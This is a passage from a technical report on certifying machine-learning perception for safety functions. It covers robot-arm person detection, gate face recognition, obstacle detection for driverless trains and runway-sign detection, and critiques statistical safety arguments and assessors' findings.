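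The project can support a claim that the developers followed a traceable process, measured the network against a stated requirement and identified several conditions in which it fails, but not a claim of PL b. The 25% miss rate is probably too high for ordinary work, because the test set was deliberately difficult, while the nine-frame calculation greatly underestimates how often misses occur together. Correcting either error requires knowing how often each situation occurs and how the detector performs in it.

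### A statistical limit for safety sensors

The calculation has another gap, because it compares a probability of missing a person with a limit on failures per hour. IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019 for sensors that protect people, provides a way to convert one into the other. Morikawa and Matsubara proposed applying it to machine learning, and give the condition as:

**P > 1 − L / D**

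Here *P* is the probability that the sensor's output is within its safe tolerance, *L* is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour, and *D* is how many times an hour the safety function has to act. For SIL 3, *L* is 10⁻⁷. The specification allows the output to be outside the tolerance with a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to *D* = 4.

For Fraunhofer's detector, *L* is 10⁻⁵ and the chance of nine independent misses is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the condition is met if people approach the arm at most about twice an hour. With ten approaches an hour, the system would need eleven frames instead of nine. That result would still depend on misses being independent, which the example of the crouching worker disproves.

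The specification defines six performance classes. The last column below comes from the failure-free test rule, at 95% confidence:

| Performance class | Permitted probability of an unsafe output | Failure-free independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1,247 |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | About 300,000 |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | About 1 million |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | About 12 million |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | About 120 million |
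| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | About 1.2 billion |

A camera taking ten images a second would record 120 million frames in about 139 days, but nearly identical frames do not count as independent tests.

Morikawa and Matsubara avoid such numbers by assuming the shape of the error distribution. In their example, a learned component measures the distance to an object, and its errors follow a normal distribution. The developer then only has to estimate the standard deviation of the errors and set the tolerance wide enough. A few hundred measurements would give a reasonably good estimate. If the standard deviation were 3 centimetres, a tolerance of about 17 centimetres on either side would satisfy the SIL 3 figure.

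This calculation may work for a simple distance sensor whose errors come from electrical noise. It is much harder to defend for a neural network, because it depends on errors so rare that the developer has never observed one. The network might be accurate to a few centimetres for everybody standing upright but miss someone who is crouching. Such a failure falls outside the distribution of the measured errors, so a few hundred measurements of upright people would not reveal it.

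Morikawa and Matsubara also compared this route with four others by cost and difficulty. Statistical evaluation and proof from earlier use scored best, although they noted that experience with the first is lacking and that the second does not allow retraining. Redundant networks came last because a developer would need at least three sufficiently different ones. An independent safety monitor was the most practical choice because the network itself then does not have to meet the SIL. For the robot arm, however, the monitor would have to distinguish people from vehicles itself or stop the arm for both.

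### Estimating performance situation by situation

*CUBICS*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Fraunhofer IKS and the Technical University of Munich, addresses part of this problem by making a separate estimate for each situation. It defines a situation as a combination of conditions, such as rain at night or fog at dawn, and can take a weighted average of the estimates.

The calculation for one situation is simple. With *r* detections and *s* misses, and no earlier information, the estimated detection rate and its uncertainty are:

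**E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)** and **u = 2 / (r + s + 2)**

The added numbers stand for two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. They barely change the estimate after thousands of real observations, but they keep it away from 0% or 100% when there are only a few.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated data with eight situations whose failure rates they knew. After 5,000 cycles the estimates had converged towards the true rates, and they remained less certain for the rare situations. They then trained a standard object detector on BDD100K, a collection of road images, and counted how many people it found:

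| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The average of 65.3% does not show the poor result in fog, which is based on only 22 people. Combining the results from each situation gives the same average, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because the combined figure accounts for the poorly tested situations and for doubt about how often each situation occurs. An engineer can respond by restricting use in fog or collecting more foggy images.

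The estimates are not conservative, though. The detector missed the only example of a truck on a foggy night, yet the method still gives a detection rate of 33% for that case. For people in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated miss rate is 75%, but an assessor would want the 95% upper bound, which is about 91% from the same 22 cases. The choice of prior also matters more when there is little data. Changing from a pessimistic prior to an optimistic one raises the estimate for fog from 22% to 28%.

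*CUBICS* also depends on sorting the evidence correctly. When the researchers deliberately moved clear-day results into the fog record, performance in fog appeared to improve. Even a small share of misplaced results had a visible effect because there were so few genuine fog results.

Within each situation, the method still treats failures as random events with a constant probability. The researchers acknowledge that failures may still cluster within a situation and that defining situations more narrowly requires more data. The number of situations also grows quickly, as with the conditions in the AMLAS example. Ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations.

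The road figures can't be transferred to a factory, but the method would suit Fraunhofer's robot arm. The natural situations to use are those where the detector had trouble: hidden people, unusual poses and unexpected clothing. Kurzidem and colleagues describe these categories but don't give a miss rate for each. With separate rates, an assessor could see whether the extra cameras and the motion detector had helped in the cases they were meant for.

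### A detector that recognises people at a gate

*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with the Swedish research institute RISE, takes another approach to protecting people from a machine. It describes a camera at the gate to a fenced area containing a rotating machine. If the network recognises an authorised person with a score of at least 95%, the gate unlocks and the machine changes to a low-energy mode. Otherwise the gate stays locked. The network therefore has to identify particular people rather than detect anyone near the machine.

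The dangerous error is admitting an unauthorised person. The students limited this error to 1% and expected about ten uses a year, so they calculated at most one false acceptance in ten years. That calculation treats every use as an attempt by an unauthorised person, so it is cautious if such attempts are rare. But one failure in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the students assigned the recognition function performance level PL c, which allows fewer than 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. By their calculation, a network that met the 1% target could still fail at nearly four times the PL c limit.

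The students collected 1,500 images of three people and 300 images of background, objects and noise, which formed an "unknown" class. They set aside about 180 of the 1,800 images for testing, trained several versions of the network and averaged the results over five runs. The best version used greyscale images and was 97.6% accurate. Full-colour images gave almost the same result, but greyscale images cropped to the face gave only 86.5%.

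The thesis does not report a false acceptance rate, and its test set was too small to show that the 1% limit was met. About 30 test images would have come from the unknown class. Even if the network had rejected all of them, the 95% upper bound on its false acceptance rate would have been about 9.5%. Demonstrating 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 attempts without an error. These attempts would have to come from a wide range of strangers, so pictures of an empty corridor would not count.

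The network is also likely to make systematic errors with strangers, because its last step divides a total of 100% among the classes it was trained on, and none of these is for unknown people. A visitor who looks somewhat like an authorised user may therefore receive a high score for that user. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson recognise this weakness and suggest comparing faces by a measure of similarity instead, so that the system can reject a face that resembles none of the stored ones.

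The students also wrote an assurance argument based on ISO/PAS 8800, with goals, assumptions and evidence. One assumption is that "limited subjects and diversity are adequate for intended use". An assessor would most want the students to prove this claim, but listing it as an assumption exempts it from needing evidence. Their argument illustrates a risk of the approach favoured by the ExamAI experts, which is that a developer can complete every branch of an assurance case without addressing the main difficulty.

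The thesis concludes that a network can behave predictably under controlled conditions. Repeated training gave similar accuracy, which is useful for reproducing the work, but a frozen network with a serious systematic fault would be just as predictable. The students acknowledge that their system is a conceptual demonstration that lacks independent test data, redundancy and fault diagnosis. They can claim a documented process that records the origin of every image and links each hazard to a requirement.

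### What a certificate covers

A supplier may advertise a learned safety product as certified when the certificate does not cover the learned function. In August 2026, the inspection company TÜV Rheinland issued a certificate for a development process. Such a certificate can show that a company has suitable procedures for its requirements, data and tests. It supports the process part of an argument for systematic capability, but a company could follow those procedures and still produce a detector that does not recognise crouching workers.

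Hardware certificates cover a camera or processor, including its random failures and design faults, and other certificates cover the software that runs a network. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 gives TensorRT, which converts a trained model into a form that runs on the final hardware, as an example of certified software. It contrasts TensorRT with TensorFlow, a common training tool that developers normally take off the shelf. Certified hardware and software make it more likely that the network's calculations are carried out correctly. However, a network can still fail to detect somebody tying a shoe when its calculations are carried out correctly, and the robot arm will then keep moving.

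A certificate for the learned function would have to name the function, the performance level or SIL, and the conditions of use, as in Reeve's example of the temperature transmitter. For a person detector, the conditions would include lighting, distance, posture and clothing, and the certificate would apply to one version of the network. Neither the detector at Fraunhofer IKS nor the one at Chalmers has such a certificate. Kurzidem and colleagues write that technical and legal difficulties still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. A buyer offered a certified detector should therefore ask for the certificate and check whether it names person detection as the function.

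## Obstacle detection for driverless trains

Driverless metros have run for decades on closed lines, where fences and platform doors keep people off the track. On an open line, the driver watches for fallen trees, cars and people, so a train with no staff on board (grade of automation 4, or GoA 4) needs a system that does the same. Railway engineers expect to build this system with machine learning, so they have to decide how to account for its mistakes.

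### Charging wrong outputs to the hardware budget

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes treating a learned model's wrong outputs like random hardware failures. Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, argue that a learned model is a statistical model, like a straight line fitted to points on a graph, so it will give wrong answers with some probability. A safety integrity level (SIL) limits the probability of dangerous random failures, and developers normally allocate all of that probability to hardware. Braband and Schäbe would reserve part of it for the model.

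In their example, a classifier measures one number for each object and calls the object "left" if the number is at or below a threshold and "right" if it is above. Calling a "left" object "right" is the dangerous error. The function has to meet SIL 1, which allows a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, and they split this limit as follows:

**0.1 = 0.05 for hardware + 0.05 for the model**

**0.05 = α + 2γ = 0.025 + 2 × 0.0125**

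Here α is the probability of the dangerous error. If the measurements of "left" objects follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation σ, and the threshold is *z*, then:

**α = 1 − Φ((z − m) / σ)**

The function Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a point. If the developer knew *m* and σ exactly, an α of 0.025 would put the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. In practice, the classifier learns both values from examples. Braband and Schäbe therefore use a pessimistic bound for each value and count γ twice, once per bound, to cover the risk that one of the bounds is wrong.

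With 100 "left" examples, the method puts the threshold about 2.56 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean. With only 10, it puts the threshold about 4.8 above, and this higher threshold makes the classifier label more "right" objects as "left".

At SIL 4 the limit is 0.0001, and the same split leaves an α of 0.000025. The threshold is then more than four standard deviations from the mean, even if the developer knows the distribution exactly. A few hundred examples cannot show whether real measurements still follow the normal curve that far out. Morikawa and Matsubara's distance sensor had the same weakness. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic and say that a real project would have to justify the assumption of normality.

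In their view, the assessment should go beyond the budget and mainly check whether the model has the right form, whether the training data represent later use, and whether the developer can detect outliers. They illustrate this with four well-known datasets that give nearly the same fitted line and summary statistics, although a graph shows that the line suits only one of them. They warn that the model may have systematic flaws if the developer cannot answer such questions.

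Braband and Schäbe end by challenging other researchers to give a safety argument for a classifier that separates two sets of points on a plane. Dong and colleagues later tried their cell model on a Siemens Mobility problem of this form. In the meantime, Braband and Schäbe recommend that critical systems include a simpler conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and itself meets the full SIL. This is not much help for obstacle detection, because a simple system that could reliably recognise obstacles would make the learned one unnecessary.

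### Can a repeatable error be random?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Trail of Bits, March 2023), Heidy Khlaaf argues that hardware failure rates are the wrong model for AI. Khlaaf criticizes the general practice of borrowing techniques from hardware safety, such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part can break. The objection applies equally to Braband and Schäbe's budget.

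Khlaaf distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic software failures, and concludes that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design problem. Machine learning worsens the problem because its behaviour is more complex. Khlaaf would instead define the operating conditions precisely and look for hazards within them.

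Khlaaf is right that these faults are systematic. Even Braband and Schäbe's own classifier always labels a "left" object "right" when its measurement is above the threshold. A classifier could also stay within the 5% limit while missing every obstacle of one uncommon type.

Braband and Schäbe are right that the error still has a probability, because chance decides which objects turn up. This is the same idea as Pai's sum over inputs. An engineer who calculates how often a train will hit something has to include the detector's misses, and leaving them out because they are systematic would mean assuming there are none. This probability can therefore go into the risk calculation, as long as nobody otherwise treats it as a hardware failure rate. Kläs and colleagues do roughly this with their two lines of argument.

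Whether a failure counts as random matters when engineers add redundancy. Two relays of the same type can back each other up because they rarely wear out at the same time. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic systems in railway signalling, therefore accepts redundancy as a defence against random hardware faults, but not against design faults. If a network's misses also counted as random, a developer could combine several mediocre detectors and multiply their miss rates to get a lower combined rate. Braband and Schäbe do not suggest this, but others have tried it.

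### Six channels on a freight train

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated whether cameras alone could make a driverless freight train safe enough at up to 120 km/h. They allow at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit of the SIL 3 band. They justify this by noting that a freight train puts fewer people at risk than a passenger train, and they expect any official target to be no stricter.

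The basic unit is a module with two channels, each with its own camera, processor and power supply. One channel uses a neural network, and the other preferably uses conventional image processing without AI. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, so the module misses an obstacle only if both channels miss it. Three modules feed a second voter, which brakes the train unless all three report a clear track, so a collision with an obstacle requires all six channels to miss it.

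Published results suggest that neither type of channel currently misses fewer than 2% of obstacles, and Gleirscher and colleagues assume 4% for each. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or has degraded camera images, twice a day:

| Arrangement | Probability of a miss | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module with two channels | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
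| Three modules | 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

(The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The final result is unaffected.)

The last figure is almost 300 times better than the limit, almost entirely because the calculation assumes that the six channels miss obstacles independently. The quality of each channel contributes little. Even if each channel missed one obstacle in ten, the same multiplication would give 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which still meets the limit.

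Even a small departure from independence invalidates the result. If one obstacle in a thousand is of a kind that all six channels miss, perhaps a grey rock on grey ballast at dusk, the hazard rate is at least 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, more than 800 times the limit. The system can stay within the limit only if such obstacles make up no more than about one in 830,000. Demonstrating that directly would take about 2.5 million obstacles under the failure-free test rule.

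Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence. For each test image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a standard statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developer retrains the network or changes its structure. The test could reveal that two channels have learned to rely on the same features. But channels that use different pixels can still fail on the same image, because an obstacle with little contrast is difficult for both. Butler and Finelli cited experiments in which separately written programs failed on the same difficult inputs, and six cameras facing the same stretch of track have even more in common than those programs did.

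Fog and snow affect all the cameras at once. The design relies on at least one channel detecting that its images are unusable, after which the train makes an emergency stop. This is a reasonable defence against dense fog, but a weaker one against light drizzle that only makes obstacles harder to see.

They treat the network's own errors more convincingly, because they assume that these errors are systematic. The method groups the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, where the network handles every image in a class the same way. Testers then draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared at least once, and calculate how many more they would need to draw to find a further class that the network wrongly treats as clear track. If many images fit no known class, the developer retrains the network and starts again. The method applies the coupon collector's problem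 from probability theory, which is to work out how many packets somebody must buy to complete a set. It looks for missing kinds of obstacle instead of estimating an average, but it can only find kinds that are in the image collection.

Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge that EN 50129 does not allow redundancy credit for failures caused by imperfect learning. They conclude that the railway standards alone cannot support certification, and turn to UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case but sets no numerical SIL targets. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues judge freight and metro trains of this type certifiable in a longer report on the same design, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). They consider high-speed passenger trains infeasible today because existing obstacle detection is reliable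 enough only up to 120 km/h. These are the researchers' own judgements of a design on paper, and no assessor had accepted the calculation.

### Where the 1% target came from

The German project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, built a prototype detector for a driverless regional train and wrote an example safety case for it. Siemens led the consortium, whose members included research institutes, standards bodies and the inspection companies TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD and TÜV SÜD. The detector had to recognise people on the track and large objects that could injure passengers in a collision.

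The project set a limit of 1% for the probability of failure on demand. It measured this through recall, the share of real obstacles that the detector finds:

**Probability of failure on demand = 1 − recall**

**Recall = obstacles found / (obstacles found + obstacles missed)**

Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß explain in Siemens Mobility's final report, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so a limit per demand made more sense than a limit per hour. Safety experts derived the limit of 1% missed obstacles using event trees, which map the possible outcomes of an encounter and their probabilities. Meller and colleagues equate this limit with SIL 2, and it is at the very top of the SIL 2 band for functions that rarely have to act. At that rate, a hundred trains that each meet one dangerous obstacle a year could together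 miss about one a year.

The freight-train calculation assumes two demands a day, or 730 a year. At that rate, the 1% target would allow each train about seven misses a year. The two figures count different things, since the freight figure includes degraded images. Still, whether a given recall is acceptable depends on how often obstacles appear, so a developer has to justify that frequency as carefully as the recall.

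*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a keynote by a Siemens engineer, gives a different reason for the target, describing it as "overall as good as driver". EU rules allow railways to justify a risk by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Zeller's wording suggests a comparison, with the driver as the similar system, while the event trees are an explicit estimate. The estimate seems better supported, because little is known about drivers.

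Both accounts also mention ATO-Risk, a German research project on acceptable risk for automated trains. Braband explains in *Approach for a Risk Analysis for Automated Train Operation* that the project's researchers expected to need explicit risk analysis for many hazards, because neither rules nor reference systems existed. The agreement between the two projects therefore gives some support to the 1%. But Röhrig (2025) found in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, TÜV Rheinland's final report on safe.trAIn, that the ATO-Risk results did not fully transfer. The ATO-Risk method gives credit for barriers that engineers maintain through periodic tests. These tests find parts that have broken since the last inspection, but a learned detector's faults are mainly systematic and present from the start.

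### How good is a train driver?

Estimates of drivers' performance differ so widely that the standard "as good as a driver" could justify very different targets. Thomas and Conrad (2025) compare two estimates in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*. One simple approach assumes that a driver makes one error per thousand hours, which leads to a rather strict target for a machine. A recent study, however, found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

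These figures measure different things. The first is a general rate of human error per hour and is not specific to obstacles. If each error makes the driver inattentive for one minute, the driver is inattentive for one minute in 60,000 and has about a 0.002% chance of missing an obstacle that appears at a random moment. The second figure is the result of an entire encounter, including the time the train needs to stop. Read as a probability of failure on demand, it is 70%.

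In many of the 70% of collisions that drivers fail to avoid, they may have seen the obstacle but too late to stop. A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 560 metres to stop, so a driver who notices a fallen tree 300 metres ahead will still hit it. This encounter would be a success when measured by recall but a failure when measured by collisions avoided. A detector with 99% recall is therefore not necessarily better than a driver who avoids 30% of collisions, because the comparison also depends on how far away the detector recognises the obstacle.

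A fair comparison would test the driver and the detector on the same obstacle at the same speed and record when each reacts. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) provides 711 measurements of drivers from controlled experiments. The researchers varied the speed, the train protection system, and the obstacle's size and colour contrast, and recorded the driver's reaction time and distance to the obstacle. Drivers may be more alert in an experiment than on an ordinary shift, so the results could overstate how well they normally perform. In 2025 a German working group was preparing DIN SPEC 91516, a specification on human performance for use in setting requirements for automated trains.

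### Five kinds of evidence around one figure

Under the failure-free test rule, 299 independent encounters with obstacles without a miss would support the 1% target at 95% confidence. A regional train would need about three centuries in service to meet that many obstacles, so testers have to stage or simulate the encounters, and someone has to choose which ones. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, a study prompted by a proposed driverless light railway in Berlin, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn that average performance can hide rare situations in which the system consistently performs poorly. The safe.trAIn safety case therefore supplements recall with five kinds of evidence, which Zeller calls pillars.

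Evidence about the development process supports the recall figure. The project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels, training data that omit some conditions, and a poor split between training and test data. The developers broke each concern down into specific goals, wrote checkable requirements, and chose a measurement or countermeasure for each. For labels, people inspected the data by hand and used software to search for inconsistencies. If a person on the track is not labelled, failing to detect that person does not count as a miss, and the measured recall is too high.

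Dissimilar redundancy allows one method to detect an obstacle that another misses. The design combined cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and learned detectors with a conventional one. Lidar can detect a person whom darkness hides from a camera, so there is more reason to expect these channels to fail independently than six cameras. According to Röhrig, however, the project considered dissimilar paths but did not implement them concretely. It also remained unclear whether the combined components performed better than the individual ones, and without evidence that they did, multiplying their miss rates is unjustified.

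Knowing why a network detects people helps in judging whether its good recall will carry over to new places. A network that has learned to recognise people should also find them on another line, but one that reacts to the background of the test images may not. The developers used saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output, and tests of whether the network had learned particular concepts. In one of these tests, "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" got identical scores. Zeller takes this to mean that the network was responding to a context common to both. If so, its recall for people on the track may depend partly on the track being in the image.

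Testing produces the recall figure and can also break it down by situation. The project used real recordings and a virtual test field, where a simulated train encounters situations too dangerous to stage. Thomas and Conrad explain that code coverage, a common check on whether software tests are complete, is almost useless here because a single random image can run through most of a network's code. They suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small domains and testing each one against its own requirement. This would address Hunter and colleagues' warning but require many more tests.

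Monitoring in operation is meant to show when the measured recall no longer applies. One monitor checked for objects outside the defined operating conditions and, in demonstrations, detected a shopping trolley and a signal box. The project also planned to observe trains in service more closely than is usual for conventional systems.

The five kinds of evidence can compensate for each other's weaknesses, as Zeller says, but only up to a point. Lidar may find a person whom the camera network misses, but good label checks do not make up for that miss. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that most of the 22 concerns had suitable methods, but the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of them: the gap between simulated and real data, unreliability in unusual cases, the model's uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. All four affect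 how far anyone can trust a recall figure outside the test set, and the first affects every result from the virtual test field.

### What the assessors concluded

The detector did not perform well enough in its first tests, and Röhrig found the safety case unconvincing in many respects. In a summary sheet for the same report, Röhrig and Walter (2025) state that the poor detection performance rules out the intended use. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* adds that the detector did not reach the required 600-metre range, and that the safety evidence was less mature than normal for conventional software.

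Röhrig argued that the project had not convincingly justified its acceptance thresholds, and doubted whether the tests were representative or numerous enough to be statistically significant. Röhrig therefore also doubted whether the error rate measured in the tests would hold in service, and thought that the interpretation of saliency maps depended heavily on the person looking at them. Nobody had examined the training and testing tools, although a fault in a training tool can end up in the network and is hard to find there.

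Despite their criticism, both TÜV assessors considered the procedure suitable in principle if developers carry it out more completely and thoroughly. The project never aimed for a finished product or a complete safety case, and late test data left less time for the assessment. The TÜV companies were also consortium members, so this was a trial assessment that could not lead to approval. Their membership makes their criticism more credible, since they had helped define the requirements and had no obvious reason to be harsh.

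Röhrig largely agrees with Khlaaf in the dispute about random failures, although Schäbe had helped write the opposing proposal at the same inspection group. Röhrig describes the detector's faults as a new kind of systematic fault that developers can neither prevent nor find by analysis as they would in conventional software. Only targeted tests reveal these faults, and no set of tests covers every scenario.

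For this reason the project added a part called "Section 2½" to the technical safety report that EN 50129 requires. It covers the uncertainties of learned components, especially dangerous malfunctions that testers have found but developers cannot correct. Retraining the network to fix one error may cause others. ONR expects a developer to correct any failure and restart the tests, whereas in Section 2½ the developer argues that the train is safe enough with a known fault still in it.

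Both TÜV companies report that assessing such an argument shifted their work from checking conformity with rules towards expert judgement of the particular case. Röhrig concludes that the method cannot yet become a general standard, and that every project will need its own argument and assessment.

### Standards and trials since then

The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, still does not recommend machine learning at any level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A developer may depart from the standard, but must justify doing so for the specific application and show that the alternative measures are effective enough for the SIL. Röhrig thinks the standard, whose German edition appeared in 2024, has strengthened the industry's reservations.

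The project produced two German specifications, both published in 2025. DIN DKE SPEC 99002 defines terms for AI in railways, and DIN DKE SPEC 99004 explains how to describe an operational design domain for trains. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, says the second gives companies and test centres a reliable basis for defining the limits of use. Neither specification sets a minimum recall.

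Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports that a converted passenger train made 49 autonomous runs between Hengelo and Enschede in the Netherlands from June to September 2025. It covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes, mostly in daylight and in dry or slightly wet weather, with a safety driver on board. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, the expected number in that time is about 0.001. The runs can show that the parts of the system work together, but they provide almost no evidence about a 1% miss rate except where the testers deliberately placed obstacles.

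The German project AutomatedTrain has also demonstrated driverless runs. According to Global Railway Review, the head of Siemens Mobility's rail infrastructure business said the project shows that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible, and the partners have done preparatory work for future standards and approvals. They have not announced an approval. Their trains are for shunting and parking, not for regional passenger services. When the system stops for an obstacle, a person in the control centre decides what happens next. Digitale Schiene Deutschland explains that this is because a human can currently judge the situation more quickly and reliably than the system.

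## Runway-sign detection in aircraft

Pilots taxi mostly by looking out of the window, and a distracted crew can overlook the red No Entry signs that mark where they must not go. Pai, of the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, examined a system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect these signs and alert the crew. Pai started from a safety target for the aircraft and derived the share of images in which the network is allowed to miss a sign. Dong and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, building up a failure probability from small cells of inputs.

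### A number for hardware and a level for software

Aircraft designers list failure conditions, such as the loss of an alert, and rate each by its worst credible effect. The severity determines two requirements. One is a numerical safety objective, an upper limit on the average probability of the failure condition. The other is a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously the developer has to specify, review and test the software and electronics. For large aeroplanes, the two normally correspond as follows:

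| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Development assurance level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |

Engineers check the numerical objective with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to the failure condition. Under recommended practice, they assign probabilities only to the hardware failures in the tree. Developers address programming errors by doing the work required for the assurance level. Aviation therefore separates numerical objectives from assurance levels more sharply than IEC 61508, which lets a developer claim the numerical target of a SIL after meeting all the requirements for that SIL.

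A learned component does not fit the usual division between systematic errors and random hardware failures, because its errors are systematic but testers can measure their rate. Pai expects regulators to require both a development assurance level and a numerical objective for such components, and includes the network's missed signs in the fault tree alongside hardware failures. Pai acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice. The justification is that a fixed model has a failure probability for any given distribution of inputs.

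### From a flight hour to a single image

A missing alert is only a minor failure condition here, because the pilots remain the main protection and the system backs them up. The limit for missing alerts is therefore 0.001 per flight hour. The full design can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

An earlier safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) set a limit of 0.0004 per flight for missed signs. This is a tenth of the total limit of 0.004, which is the hourly limit added up over an assumed four-hour flight. An aircraft passes two No Entry signs on an average flight, so the limit for each sign is 0.0002, or one miss in 5,000 signs.

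At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres in the 3 seconds that the pilot needs to react, and another 20 metres while braking. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves it about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find each one. It has 12 images in that time, or about ten a second.

A single detection could be a false alarm, so the software confirms a sign only if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system misses the sign if the network fails in 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, and the images are independent, the binomial distribution gives:

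**P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* = 7 to 12**

Here C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. For a network that misses the sign in 10% of images, the terms are:

| Images missed | Ways to choose them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 0.0000468 |
| 8 | 495 | 0.0000032 |
| 9 to 12 | 299 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | | 0.0000502 |

A network that misses one image in ten would therefore miss about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the limit. It would reach the limit at a per-image miss rate of about 12.4%, so Pai's requirement of 10% leaves some margin.

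The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation threshold:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest per-image miss rate that meets the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 17.2% |
| 6 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 8.3% |
| 12 | 0.0017% |

(Pai reads slightly higher values off a graph, 17.7% and 8.7% for thresholds of 5 and 7.) With a threshold of 1, even a very poor network would be acceptable, but one false detection would be enough to alert the crew. Dmitriev and colleagues had used the Poisson distribution instead and allowed a miss rate of 19% with a threshold of 5. By the binomial formula, that network would miss about 0.04% of signs, twice the limit.

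If a missed sign were a major failure condition instead of a minor one, the limit would be a hundred times lower, at 0.000002 per sign. With a threshold of 6, the per-image miss rate would only have to fall from 12.4% to about 6% to meet this limit. An assessor should be suspicious of this calculation, because halving the per-image miss rate makes the system a hundred times safer only under the assumption that the images fail independently.

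### Twelve images of the same sign

All 12 images show the same sign in the same light, from nearly the same direction, within little more than a second, so their errors are no more independent than those in Fraunhofer's nine frames. In the extreme case, the network recognises each sign either in all 12 images or in none. The chance of missing a sign then equals the per-image miss rate, so 12 images are no better than one. At 10%, that chance is 500 times the limit.

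Much weaker dependence between errors can also make the system exceed the limit. Suppose the sun is low in 5% of approaches and the network misses the sign in half of the images from those approaches, but in only 7.9% of the images from all others. The average miss rate is still 10%, and the errors within each approach are independent. With a low sun, 39% of the signs go unconfirmed, so the system misses about 1.9% of all signs, almost a hundred times the limit.

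A high per-image miss rate can also be harmless. A distant sign fills only a few pixels, so a network might miss every sign in the first four images and find it in the remaining eight:

| Network | Per-image miss rate | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Misses images independently | 10% | 0.005% |
| Never recognises one sign in ten | 10% | 10% |
| Misses the first four images of every sign | 33% | 0% |

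The third network would fail Pai's per-image requirement although it never misses a sign, and the second would pass.

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent and that the binomial model's conditions are not met, but argues that the calculation serves only to set requirements. To verify them, the developer has to use realistic, dependent image sequences and show, among other things, that the complete component misses fewer than 0.0002 of the signs. The network that never recognises one sign in ten would fail that test.

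This is a good answer if someone tests whole approaches. The failure-free test rule requires about 15,000 approaches without a missed sign for 95% confidence, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. An airline that recorded video could collect that many, although repeated approaches to the same sign provide less evidence. A major failure condition would require 1.5 million approaches. A developer may well prefer to test single images, which are far easier to collect, and the 10% requirement could make those tests look sufficient.

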